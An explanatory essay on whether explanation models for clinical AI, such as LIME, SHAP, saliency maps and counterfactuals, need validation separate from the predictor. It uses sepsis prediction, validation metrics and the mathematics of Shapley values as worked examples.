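# Validating explanation models before clinical use

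## Predictors, explanation models and clinical validation

Many medical AI systems have two parts. A predictor takes in a patient's data and returns a risk score, a category or a diagnosis. An explanation model is a separate method that produces an account of why the predictor gave that output, usually a list of influential measurements or a coloured map over a scan. Statisticians have long-established methods for testing predictors. A newer and less settled question is whether explanation models need their own tests, and how strict those tests should be.

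Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a good running example because hospitals already use sepsis predictors on a large scale. Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company counted 731 hospitals using it by August 2025. The model combines many small decision trees and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and medication.

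Suppose a hospital shows a nurse a score of 50 and, on the same screen, a short list of what affected it: high lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen) and a high temperature raised the score, and normal blood pressure lowered it. The predictor produces the score, and an explanation model produces the list. Nothing on the screen indicates whether the list is right.

### Readable models and post hoc explanations

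Some systems need no explanation model because they use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough to read directly. For example, a bedside scoring sheet might give two points for high lactate and one for fever, then use the total as its prediction.

A post hoc explanation is produced after the prediction, by a separate model. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) describes how this is usually done. A second algorithm looks for a simple function that closely approximates the predictor's outputs. Developers fit it to those outputs and not to the original patient data, so in the sepsis case the explanation model is not trained on which patients had sepsis. If the predictor is wrong about a patient, a good explanation will accurately describe the wrong prediction.

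The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case against this arrangement. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that an explanation that matched the predictor perfectly would make the predictor unnecessary, so any explanation worth having must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the predictor 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%. Rudin also disputes that complex models are much more accurate than simple ones on tables of meaningful measurements, the kind of data a sepsis model mostly uses. Babic and colleagues accept that point for simple records but think it fails for images and genetic sequences, where giving up complex models could reduce accuracy.

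### How the common explanations work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to a predictor's behaviour around a single patient. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the software makes many altered copies of the patient's record by switching entries off at random, runs the predictor on every copy, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real record. It then fits a linear formula to the weighted outputs, using only a handful of inputs, and the formula's coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the predictor, L measures how badly g matches f near the patient, π sets what counts as near, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the paper's example, a predictor diagnoses flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence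 for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the predictor is highly non-linear even close to the patient. They considered the method fairly robust to the randomness of the copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), by contrast, treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty.

SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a base value, the average score the predictor would give with nothing known about the patient. They then reveal the inputs one at a time and record how far each one moves the expected score. An input's effect can depend on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders, a rule borrowed from the Shapley value in game theory. For example, the base value might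 be 10 and a patient's score 50, with lactate and temperature as the only inputs. If revealing lactate first moves the score to 30, temperature then adds 20. If revealing temperature first moves it only to 16, lactate then adds 34. Lactate's average is 27 and temperature's is 13, which add up to 50 with the base value. Rudin's point about imperfect agreement therefore takes a different form here, because the total matches the score but the split depends on how the method fills in the inputs not yet revealed.

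For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) calculate the derivative of the predictor's score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. One pass of backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, gives all the derivatives. The software drops the plus and minus signs and paints the largest values brightest. On a chest X-ray, a bright patch marks a place where a tiny change would shift the pneumonia score the most. It does not show that the patch is diseased or, because the signs are gone, whether the patch counted for or against pneumonia. Rudin reproduces heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, and the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

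A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. For example, if a patient's lactate had been 1.9 instead of 4.2, the score would have stayed below the alert threshold. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a way to find such explanations by search. The search holds the predictor fixed and looks for an altered record x′ that brings the score close to a target y′ while staying near the real record x. It does this by minimising λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) and raising λ until the score is close enough. In one result from a diabetes dataset, a woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level had been 154.3. The choice of the distance d affects the result. In a first run on law-school records, the search proposed a value of 0.3 for a race variable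 that could only be 0 or 1. Limits on the allowed values prevent such impossible results, but the method still treats the inputs as independent. It may lower a patient's lactate without changing any related measurement, which would seldom happen in a real patient.

LIME and Kernel SHAP are both fitted models. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any predictor, estimates the shares by weighted regression. For a linear predictor with independent inputs, however, SHAP needs no fitting, because each share is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. A gradient saliency map is also a calculation, and a counterfactual is the result of a search. Lundberg and Lee nonetheless propose viewing any explanation of a prediction as a model in itself, which helps when checking it. A fitted explanation can go wrong as other fitted models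 do, through too few samples or too simple a shape, while a calculation can be numerically perfect but measure something other than what the reader wants to know.

It is hard to say how often that happens, but there is plenty of opportunity for it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of 105 works, concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Each method must assume, for example, what an "absent" input means or what to compare the patient with. The survey cites an experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Part of that disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions, not because of error, but a clinician who sees a single list cannot tell which question it answers. An attribution is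 also not a causal effect, so a share of 27 points for lactate does not mean that a drug that lowered lactate would make the patient safer.

### How researchers validate a clinical predictor

Validation begins with the model's intended use: the patients, the setting, the moment and the decision. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that the test data should match all of these. For instance, a model for use before surgery cannot use measurements from the operation. Epic advises against relying on its sepsis score in the first hour of care if the patient has no complete blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell under this exception.

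Researchers also need a reference standard, the definition of the outcome that decides whether a prediction was right. Sepsis has several. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the Epic model on 198,494 hospital encounters, with the scores hidden from staff, and tested its predictions against three of these definitions. Under one definition, 2.9% of encounters counted as sepsis, compared with 1.2% under another. The model's accuracy on the usual 0.5-to-1 scale ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition.

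That scale is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It measures discrimination, or how well the scores separate patients with the condition from patients without it. For sepsis, it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 80 and 40, and three without it score 60, 20 and 10. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every patient with sepsis scores higher than every patient without it.

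Calibration, unlike the AUROC, measures whether predicted risks agree with what happens. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should turn out to have sepsis. If only 10 do, the predicted risk is twice the true risk for that group. Dividing all five scores above by ten would leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the ranking is unchanged, but anyone reading the scores as percentages would draw very different conclusions. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk. Averages can also hide poor calibration. Riley and colleagues tested a model for death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients and found that the total number of predicted deaths was almost exactly right, but the model overestimated the risk for patients with predicted risks above 20%. They thought it might still be useful, since treatment decisions in that setting depend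 on much lower risks. To judge usefulness, they recommend net benefit, which weighs the gain from acting on correct predictions against the harm from acting on false ones.

Internal validation measures all this on the population the development data came from. It guards against overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its dataset. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, illustrate the problem with models of death after trauma built from samples of different sizes. When tested on the data used to build them, models from small samples had AUROCs from 0.7 to nearly 1, compared with 0.815 for the full dataset. Resampling methods such as bootstrapping correct for much of this optimism.

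External validation uses patients from another place or period, and many predictors perform worse than expected in it. External AUROCs for the first Epic sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* recounts. The second version did better, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 in Wong and colleagues' study of 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. But the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, and at those thresholds only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis.

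A predictor can work badly for some groups of patients even when its overall figures are good, so researchers repeat the analysis by age, sex, ethnicity and setting. Wong and colleagues found no major deviations by demographic group after accounting for how common sepsis was. Dutta and colleagues found a larger difference between settings, where the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care.

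None of this establishes that patients benefit. Staff may ignore a good alert or follow a bad one, so Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how a system performs when its intended users use it, and to rely more on clinical trials for riskier devices. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,217 patients before and after another sepsis predictor, COMPOSER, was introduced in two emergency departments. The introduction was associated with a 17% relative fall in mortality, according to a later paper, *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that something else improved in the meantime. Randomised trials address this problem and are feasible in this field, as Wong and colleagues cite a 2022 randomised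 study of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department.

After release, a model needs monitoring because patients, treatments and habits change. Dutta and colleagues recalculated accuracy each week and saw no drift over their study period. A live alert makes monitoring harder because it may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the sepsis definition used to score the model, so a predictor can appear more accurate just because people act on it. For reasons like these, Collins and colleagues object to calling any model "validated", as if validation were permanent.

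### Four properties of an explanation

An AUROC of 0.92 measures the performance of the predictor's score, not the quality of the explanatory list shown beside it. Evaluating the list requires other measures, which have a confusing number of names in the literature. Most of them assess one or more of four properties.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the predictor computed. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) calls this fidelity and divides it into soundness (the explanation is true to the predictor) and completeness (it contains enough to work out the output). An explanation model can match the predictor's outputs without being faithful. Rudin gives the example of a predictor of reoffending that uses age and criminal record. Because both correlate with race, an explanation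 model built on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the predictor never used race.

Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what medical experts would expect. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, treat this as a separate check from formal measures of quality, and the sepsis case shows why. Any doctor would expect lactate and blood pressure on the list, so a list with those two entries looks right regardless of what the predictor used. The first Epic model used antibiotics among its inputs, so a faithful list for it could have put "antibiotics ordered" near the top. That would be an odd reason to suspect sepsis, but a hospital would want to know about it before buying the model.

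An explanation is stable if it stays the same across repeat runs, trivial changes to the input and retrained versions of the predictor. Babic and colleagues note that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that even experts may be unable to justify the difference. Retraining matters in practice for sepsis models, because all four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues tuned the predictor on their own records before switching it on. Stability alone is of little value, because a display that gave lactate as the explanation for every patient would be perfectly stable.

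An explanation is useful if it helps a particular person do a particular job. Markus and colleagues stress that this depends on the user's expertise and reason for wanting an explanation. The entry "antibiotics ordered" would be valuable to an engineer looking for faults in the first Epic model, but a nurse who has just hung the antibiotic drip would already know it.

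## The argument for validating explanations separately

A nurse's screen shows a sepsis score of 50 beside a short list of reasons. The list can be wrong even when the score is right, and staff may act on the list. Tests of the score do not measure errors in the list, so a claim that the list is accurate or helpful needs evidence about the list itself.

### Why tests of the predictor are not enough

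Few people in this debate deny that explanations have errors of their own. Rudin points out that when a hospital suspects a fault, it has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, lists instability, limited fidelity to the predictor's logic and too little clinical validation among the failings of current methods.

Experiments are needed to establish whether clinicians act on explanations, but an example shows how they might. In *Causality in Explainable AI*, from the British healthcare AI research hub CHAI, a system flags a patient for sepsis and the explanation names low blood pressure as the leading factor. Even if accurate, the explanation shows only that the predictor used blood pressure. A doctor will be tempted to conclude that sepsis has made the blood pressure fall and that treatment is urgent, which may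 be true but does not follow from the explanation. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) describes two ways such a causal reading can go wrong. It can confirm what the clinician already believed, or lead the clinician to dismiss a good predictor because the explanation conflicts with medical knowledge.

A supporting reason can also make a bad recommendation look better. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* describes a case from Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. For a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, the system recommended a drug used only for cancer that has, and cited a study showing that the drug was effective. A cancer specialist would spot that mistake at once, but might miss a less obvious one.

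The usual tests of a predictor cannot detect any of this. An AUROC depends only on each patient's score and outcome. If a programmer replaced every list on the sepsis screen with five measurements drawn at random, the AUROC and calibration would not change.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, show the same gap with real predictors. They trained three neural networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis, and made heatmaps for each network at an early and a late stage of training. To keep changes in accuracy out of the comparison, they used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. They measured the overlap between early and late heatmaps as the area both covered divided by the area either covered. Two of the networks, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3,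 ended with the same AUROC (0.998) and accuracy (97.3%), but with a heatmap method called LayerCAM, the overlap was 0.52 for ResNet50V2 and 0.78 for InceptionV3.

Part of that difference may be real, because the networks changed between the two stages and a faithful heatmap should change with them. But the result also depended on the heatmap method. InceptionV3 looked the most stable of the three networks with LayerCAM, while the third network, DenseNet201, looked the most stable with a related method, Grad-CAM++. On COVID-19 images, the overlap for InceptionV3 was 0.72 with LayerCAM and 0.40 with Grad-CAM++. Both methods were applied to the same two versions of the network, and a hospital could not have predicted from its AUROC that they would differ.

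One kind of predictor study, a clinical trial in which staff use the whole display, can pick up errors in explanations because misleading explanations could lead to worse care. But if every clinician sees both the score and the explanation, nobody can tell what the explanation contributed, and a very good predictor could hide the harm from a bad explanation. Measuring the explanation's effect requires a comparison group that sees only the score.

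The evidence an explanation needs depends on the claim someone makes for it. "These inputs raised the score" is a claim about faithfulness, which researchers can test without clinicians. "This display helps doctors notice false alarms" is a claim about doctors. A hospital that shows only the score makes neither claim and needs no evidence for either. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023), a survey, found no common culture of clinically validating explanation methods. Its checklist for judging a study has separate questions on whether a clinician has examined the predictions and whether anyone has validated the explanations with a clinician or in a clinical setting.

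### What "the same validation" can mean

Researchers can test explanations as rigorously as they test predictors, but not with exactly the same tests. They can compare a sepsis score with a record of who developed sepsis, but no medical record contains the true reasons for the score. For an explanation, they can state in advance who will use it and for what, and choose a measure that fits that purpose. They can then validate it externally, report results separately for each group of patients and monitor it after release, as they would for a predictor.

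The steps above imply that an explanation needs evidence of its own, but not that it needs as much evidence as the predictor. That stronger claim also requires that the explanation can affect patients as much as the prediction can. This is plausible in some cases. A doctor who already suspects sepsis learns little from a high score, but an explanation that points to the urine rather than the lungs could influence which scan the doctor orders or which antibiotic the patient gets. It is much less plausible for an explanation that staff can open only through a menu and rarely do. Equal rigour is therefore a reasonable default for explanations that clinicians see while making decisions, and less may be enough elsewhere.

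*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) also makes the standard depend on the use. It sets three conditions that an explanation method should meet before anyone uses it to choose a treatment. The same relationships should matter across several different kinds of machine learning model, changing the inputs that doctors can modify should change the output, and the changed output should match what happens to real patients. The last condition is very demanding because, for example, patients whose lactate doctors have lowered must do better, not just get a lower score from the model. The paper accepts that explanations that fail these conditions might still help clinicians identify patients who look stable but are at risk.

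### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital tests a predictor on 1,000 patients and finds that 900 predictions are correct, but 200 of the 1,000 explanations are wrong, meaning that they don't describe what the predictor computed. (Real explanations are often partly right, so a real study would need a rule for what counts as wrong.) If explanations are wrong equally often for correct and incorrect predictions, then a fifth of the 900 correct predictions, or 180, come with a misleading explanation.

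The case for separate validation rests mainly on those 180 patients, all of whom the predictor's own results count as successes. A doctor who finds the explanation implausible may ignore a correct warning, and one who finds it convincing may look for the wrong problem. All 180 patients could be harmed in these ways, but some won't be, because their doctors will ignore the explanation.

The errors may well not be independent. For example, both models might do badly on unusual patients. The table shows the independent case and the two extremes.

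| How the errors fall | Both right | Prediction right, explanation wrong | Prediction wrong, explanation right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 720 | 180 | 80 | 20 |
| Together as often as possible | 800 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Never together | 700 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

If the wrong predictions and wrong explanations occur in the same cases, fewer correct predictions have a misleading reason. There are still at least 100, because there are 200 wrong explanations and only 100 wrong predictions. Complete overlap is also the worst pattern for a doctor who reads explanations to catch the predictor's mistakes, since none of the 100 wrong predictions comes with its true reason. If the errors never overlap, the doctor sees the true reason for every wrong prediction and has a chance to notice that it makes no medical sense, but 200 correct predictions have a misleading reason.

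In all three rows, the predictor is right 90% of the time and the explanation is right 80% of the time. A hospital could not tell from those two figures alone which row described its system. To find out, it has to check predictions and explanations on the same patients and count how often each combination occurs.

Errors can also cluster in one group of patients. If 250 of the 1,000 patients are in intensive care and account for 150 of the wrong explanations, 60% of explanations in intensive care are wrong, compared with about 7% elsewhere. The overall figure of 80% correct would then be too high for intensive care and too low for the other patients.

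Rudin treats even one wrong explanation in ten as a reason to distrust all the explanations and, as a result, the predictor. The example supports distrusting the explanations, because a nurse cannot tell which 200 are wrong, but it does not support distrusting the predictor. The hospital counted the 900 correct predictions by comparing them with patients' outcomes, so they are still correct even when the explanation is bad.

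### Relying on the predictor or replacing it

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two main positions in the wider debate. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using a predictor's output if the predictor has met the safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the clinician must also have a post hoc explanation that lets them understand why the predictor gave that output. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether explanations are necessary, and no trend over time.

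Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, are among the best-known supporters of relying on validation. They think current explanation methods are unlikely to achieve the trust, transparency and reduction in bias that people hope for when decisions concern individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation of the predictor as a more direct route to these goals, and they caution against requiring explanations.

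Babic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They say post hoc explanations give readers "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the predictor works. They also doubt that explanations help after something has gone wrong, because a modern system may have several opaque components and an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each. Besides clinical trials, they suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes. They make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce resource, such as a place on a dialysis machine, where they would use an inherently interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires the rules to be clear in advance.

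Neither group proposes validating explanations to the same standard as predictors. A hospital that follows their advice completely doesn't need to, because it displays no explanations. The problem arises when a hospital validates the predictor but displays an explanation anyway. The Validation View justifies using the score, but it doesn't support the explanation.

Rudin would replace the predictor with an interpretable model, one that people can read. The explanation would then be faithful, because the rule people read is the rule that produces the score, but it may still not help its users. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, cites research in which people had trouble detecting glitches even in quite simple interpretable models because they had too much information to take in. So an interpretable model would need fewer tests than a predictor with a separate explanation model, but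 it would still need to be tested with clinicians.

### Defending imperfect explanations

Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctors and patients make together. In an example he takes from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it ranked this operation above the alternatives, and she needs to know why to make an informed choice.

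Holm accepts that the explanation will be a simplification, but so is the ideal gas law, which still helps people understand how gases behave. For Holm, the real challenge is to produce explanation models that meet the standards of validated scientific models. That comes close to the case for separate validation. Physicists know under which conditions the ideal gas law fails and roughly how badly, but a nurse looking at a list of sepsis factors has no such information about the list.

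Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer seven criticisms of explanations. They concede that explanations can be unreliable and that users misread them, but point out that researchers also misuse p-values and nobody gives up significance testing for that reason. They recommend better methods and trained users. They also think explanations work better for health records than for images. A highlighted patch of pixels could mean many things, while a clinician who sees that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction can judge whether that is sensible. They say explanations do not replace rigorous evaluation of the predictor. They suggest that developers should have to justify their choice of explanation technique, which is much less demanding than validating the explanation.

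Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the predictor's reasoning. They cite a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how changing a model's inputs would change its output. A doctor who can do that understands something about the system, even if the explanation is approximate. They also cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with saliency maps than without. To reduce the risks, Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining several explanations or requiring clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the system's.

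This argument gives good reason to think that some inexact explanations are useful, but it does not count against testing them, because the evidence for their benefits comes from tests. Hatherley and colleagues themselves call for more research into when explanations improve performance. A result for saliency maps on lung X-rays does not show that a list of factors helps with sepsis, just as one predictor's AUROC does not apply to another predictor.

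Gerdes (2024) combines the two views in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, asking for both practical explanations that help a doctor and patient decide together and thorough validation of the system in real clinical settings. Elangovan and Ting come closer to this section's argument. They want researchers to test claims about stability with several explanation methods, and companies to name the method in their submissions to regulators. But stability is only one property of an explanation, and none of these authors goes as far as claiming that explanations need validation as rigorous as the predictor's.

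### Objections

**Doctors use some drugs without knowing how they work.** Blackman and Veerapen quote defenders of opaque AI who give acetaminophen, metformin and many antidepressants as examples. Trials have established that these drugs work, and the defenders would judge a predictor the same way. Babic and colleagues add that a doctor may know little about the trials behind a drug and still have good reason to trust it, because regulators and other experts have examined it.

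Critics think predictors are less like drugs than this suggests. Grote argues that the results of a drug trial often hold in ordinary practice, whereas a predictor can fail at another hospital in the same city. His example is an eye-disease system that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. Cinà and colleagues prefer to compare predictors with X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate. Blackman and Veerapen reply that failures to generalise stem from the algorithm and its training data, and that a doctor can compare a patient with the training data without an explanation of the output.

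Whoever is right, the comparison with drugs only supports using a predictor that gives no explanation. The sepsis screen is more like a drug that comes with a leaflet written for each patient about why it will work for them, and a trial of the drug would not show that the leaflets were correct.

**Nobody validates human explanations.** Experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and their explanations can be biased and overconfident. Hatherley and colleagues ask why software should have to meet a higher standard. One reply, which Grote attributes to Günther and Kasirzadeh, is that faults in technical systems come from people's poor design choices, so other people need to be able to examine the technical details. Scale also matters, because a consultant who habitually gives bad reasons affects one department, while a flaw in an explanation model could reach every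 hospital that installs it.

Software is also much easier to test. A researcher can remove lactate from 10,000 records, rerun the predictor and see whether the scores change as the explanations imply, which nobody can do with a consultant. The objection is still a reason to examine doctors' explanations more closely, and it would be useful to compare them with the software's in an experiment.

**There is no ground truth.** *Fool Me Once?* (2024) notes that one decision can have several correct explanations, and that people judge explanations by different criteria, such as plausibility, faithfulness and clarity. Without a single right answer, it is hard to see what an explanation would be validated against.

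This objection rules out a single score for the quality of an explanation, but explanations can still be tested. Several explanations of a sepsis score might be acceptable, but one that attributes most of the score to an input the predictor never used is wrong. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that developers can check whether an explanation has identified the features that produced the output. They can run LIME on different models trained on the same data and see whether the explanation changes, or compare the results of several explanation methods.

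Such checks need careful interpretation, because two models trained on the same data may rely on different inputs, in which case their explanations should differ. Two explanation methods may also agree because they share a mistaken assumption. Usefulness is easier to test, because researchers can check whether clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than without it. Predictors also lack a perfect reference standard, as the competing definitions of sepsis show, but researchers still validate them.

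**Explanations that only developers see carry less risk.** This is largely right, and several critics of bedside explanations accept explanations as tools for developers. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes Ghassemi's view that apparently transparent advice can make doctors overconfident, but that explanations can and should help people audit AI systems for flaws and bias. Babic and colleagues see no problem with researchers using several approximations to generate ideas that they then test. A developer can look at hundreds of explanations before drawing a conclusion, and a wrong idea usually wastes time rather than hurting a patient.

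Some risk remains, because developers use explanations to decide which predictors reach patients. Cinà and colleagues suggest that explanations could help developers discard clinically implausible models before a trial. A misleading explanation could cause them to discard a good model or keep a bad one. Grote describes a study of COVID-19 predictors in which many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders rather than signs of disease. He thinks saliency maps can reveal glaring cases like these, but he recounts tests in which the maps often looked the same for a trained network and an untrained one. Before concluding from a saliency map centred on the lungs that a predictor is sound, a developer needs to know how often an unsound predictor would produce a similar map.

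## Mathematical limits of attribution scores

SHAP follows an exact formula, so mathematicians can prove which conclusions its scores support. Most of the problems below remain even when the software calculates every score perfectly.

### The Shapley formula

The Shapley value dates from 1953 and divides a group's winnings among its members. SHAP treats a predictor's inputs as the members and the score as the winnings. Let v(S) be the expected score when only the inputs in a set S are known. With n inputs, the contribution of input i is

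φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the expected score when i joins the set, and the fraction in front of it is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For lactate in the earlier sepsis example, the formula gives ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 16) = 27.

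The contributions always add up to the score minus the base value, a property known as completeness or efficiency. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out three further axioms:

- Symmetry: two inputs that always change the expected score by the same amount get equal contributions.
- Dummy: an input that never changes the expected score gets zero.
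- Additivity: if a predictor is the sum of two others, an input's contribution to it is the sum of its contributions to those two.

Only Shapley's formula satisfies all of these axioms, and its supporters often cite this uniqueness as the reason to use it. Kumar and colleagues reply that the uniqueness depends on additivity, which suits predictors that add up separate effects but has no obvious justification for others. Their counterexample is a predictor that multiplies two independent inputs, each with an average of zero. If a patient's values are 4 and 0.5, the score is 2. Knowing either value alone leaves the expected score at zero, so SHAP gives each input a contribution of 1. But raising the 4 by one unit would increase the score to 2.5, while raising the 0.5 by one unit would increase it to 6.

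### What it means to remove an input

The formula does not define v(S). A predictor usually cannot run with an input such as temperature left blank, so the software has to fill in a value. It can draw that value from other patients regardless of this patient's known inputs, which researchers call the interventional or marginal approach, or only from patients who match this one on the known inputs, which is the conditional or observational approach. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, which vital signs and blood tests rarely are.

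The smallest example has two inputs, x1 and x2, and is a variant of one in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). The predictor outputs x1 and ignores x2, but the two inputs are equal in every patient. They could be two fields for the same temperature reading, one copied from the other, both recorded as degrees above average. For a patient whose reading is 2 degrees above average, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so SHAP divides 2 points between the inputs.

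| Known inputs | Expected score, replacing inputs independently | Expected score, conditioning on known inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 2 | 2 |
| x2 only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The columns differ only where x2 alone is known. Under independent replacement, the software feeds the predictor a random patient's x1, which averages 0. Under conditioning, it sets x1 to 2, because x2 = 2 implies x1 = 2. Under independent replacement, x1 therefore gets ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 0) = 2, and x2 gets ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 0. Under conditioning, each gets ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 1.

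Both calculations are correct, but a clinician could draw opposite conclusions from them. If they see 2 and 0, they might decide that the second field has no bearing on the patient's risk, although it holds the same information as the first. If they see 1 and 1, they might think the predictor used two separate pieces of evidence and that a fault in either field would affect only half the score. In fact, a fault in the first field would affect the whole score, while a fault in the second would change nothing.

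Janzing and colleagues favour independent replacement because an input the predictor ignores should get a score of zero. They also note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning but approximated it by independent replacement because conditioning is hard to compute. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes the same mismatch. Conditioning can also be justified, for example when an auditor looking for a stand-in for race wants to see influence that reaches the predictor's output through a related input.

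Kumar and colleagues call the choice between independent replacement and conditioning a catch-22. Independent replacement can create impossible patient records. If a record contains systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, the software may change one and leave the other two, producing a combination absent from the predictor's training data. The predictor's erratic output on such records is still used to calculate the contributions. Conditioning avoids this but needs a statistical model of how every combination of inputs relates to the rest, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds the results highly sensitive to sparse data.

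With conditioning, the contributions also depend on how many fields describe the same thing. Suppose the sepsis record gains a second copy of the temperature and the predictor's scores stay the same. Under Kumar and colleagues' equations, lactate's contribution then rises from 27 to 29.3, while temperature's falls from 13 to a combined 10.7, or 5.3 for each copy.

### From contribution to treatment

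None of these numbers measures the effect of a treatment. Suppose the patient in the two-field example takes paracetamol and their temperature returns to average. Both fields fall to 0, and so does the score. That is a drop of 2 points, twice the contribution of 1 assigned to each field. The contributions of 2 and 0 do give the right drop in this very simple case, but the patient still has the infection and may be in as much danger as before.

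Clinicians therefore have to distinguish between how entering a different number would change the score, how a change in the patient's body would change the score, and how that bodily change would affect the patient. Janzing and colleagues state that their "interventions" are changes to an algorithm's inputs and that they make no claim about causes in the outside world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also accounts for how changing one input may change another. It splits each contribution into direct and indirect parts, but someone has to supply the causal relationships, and the result still describes only the prediction.

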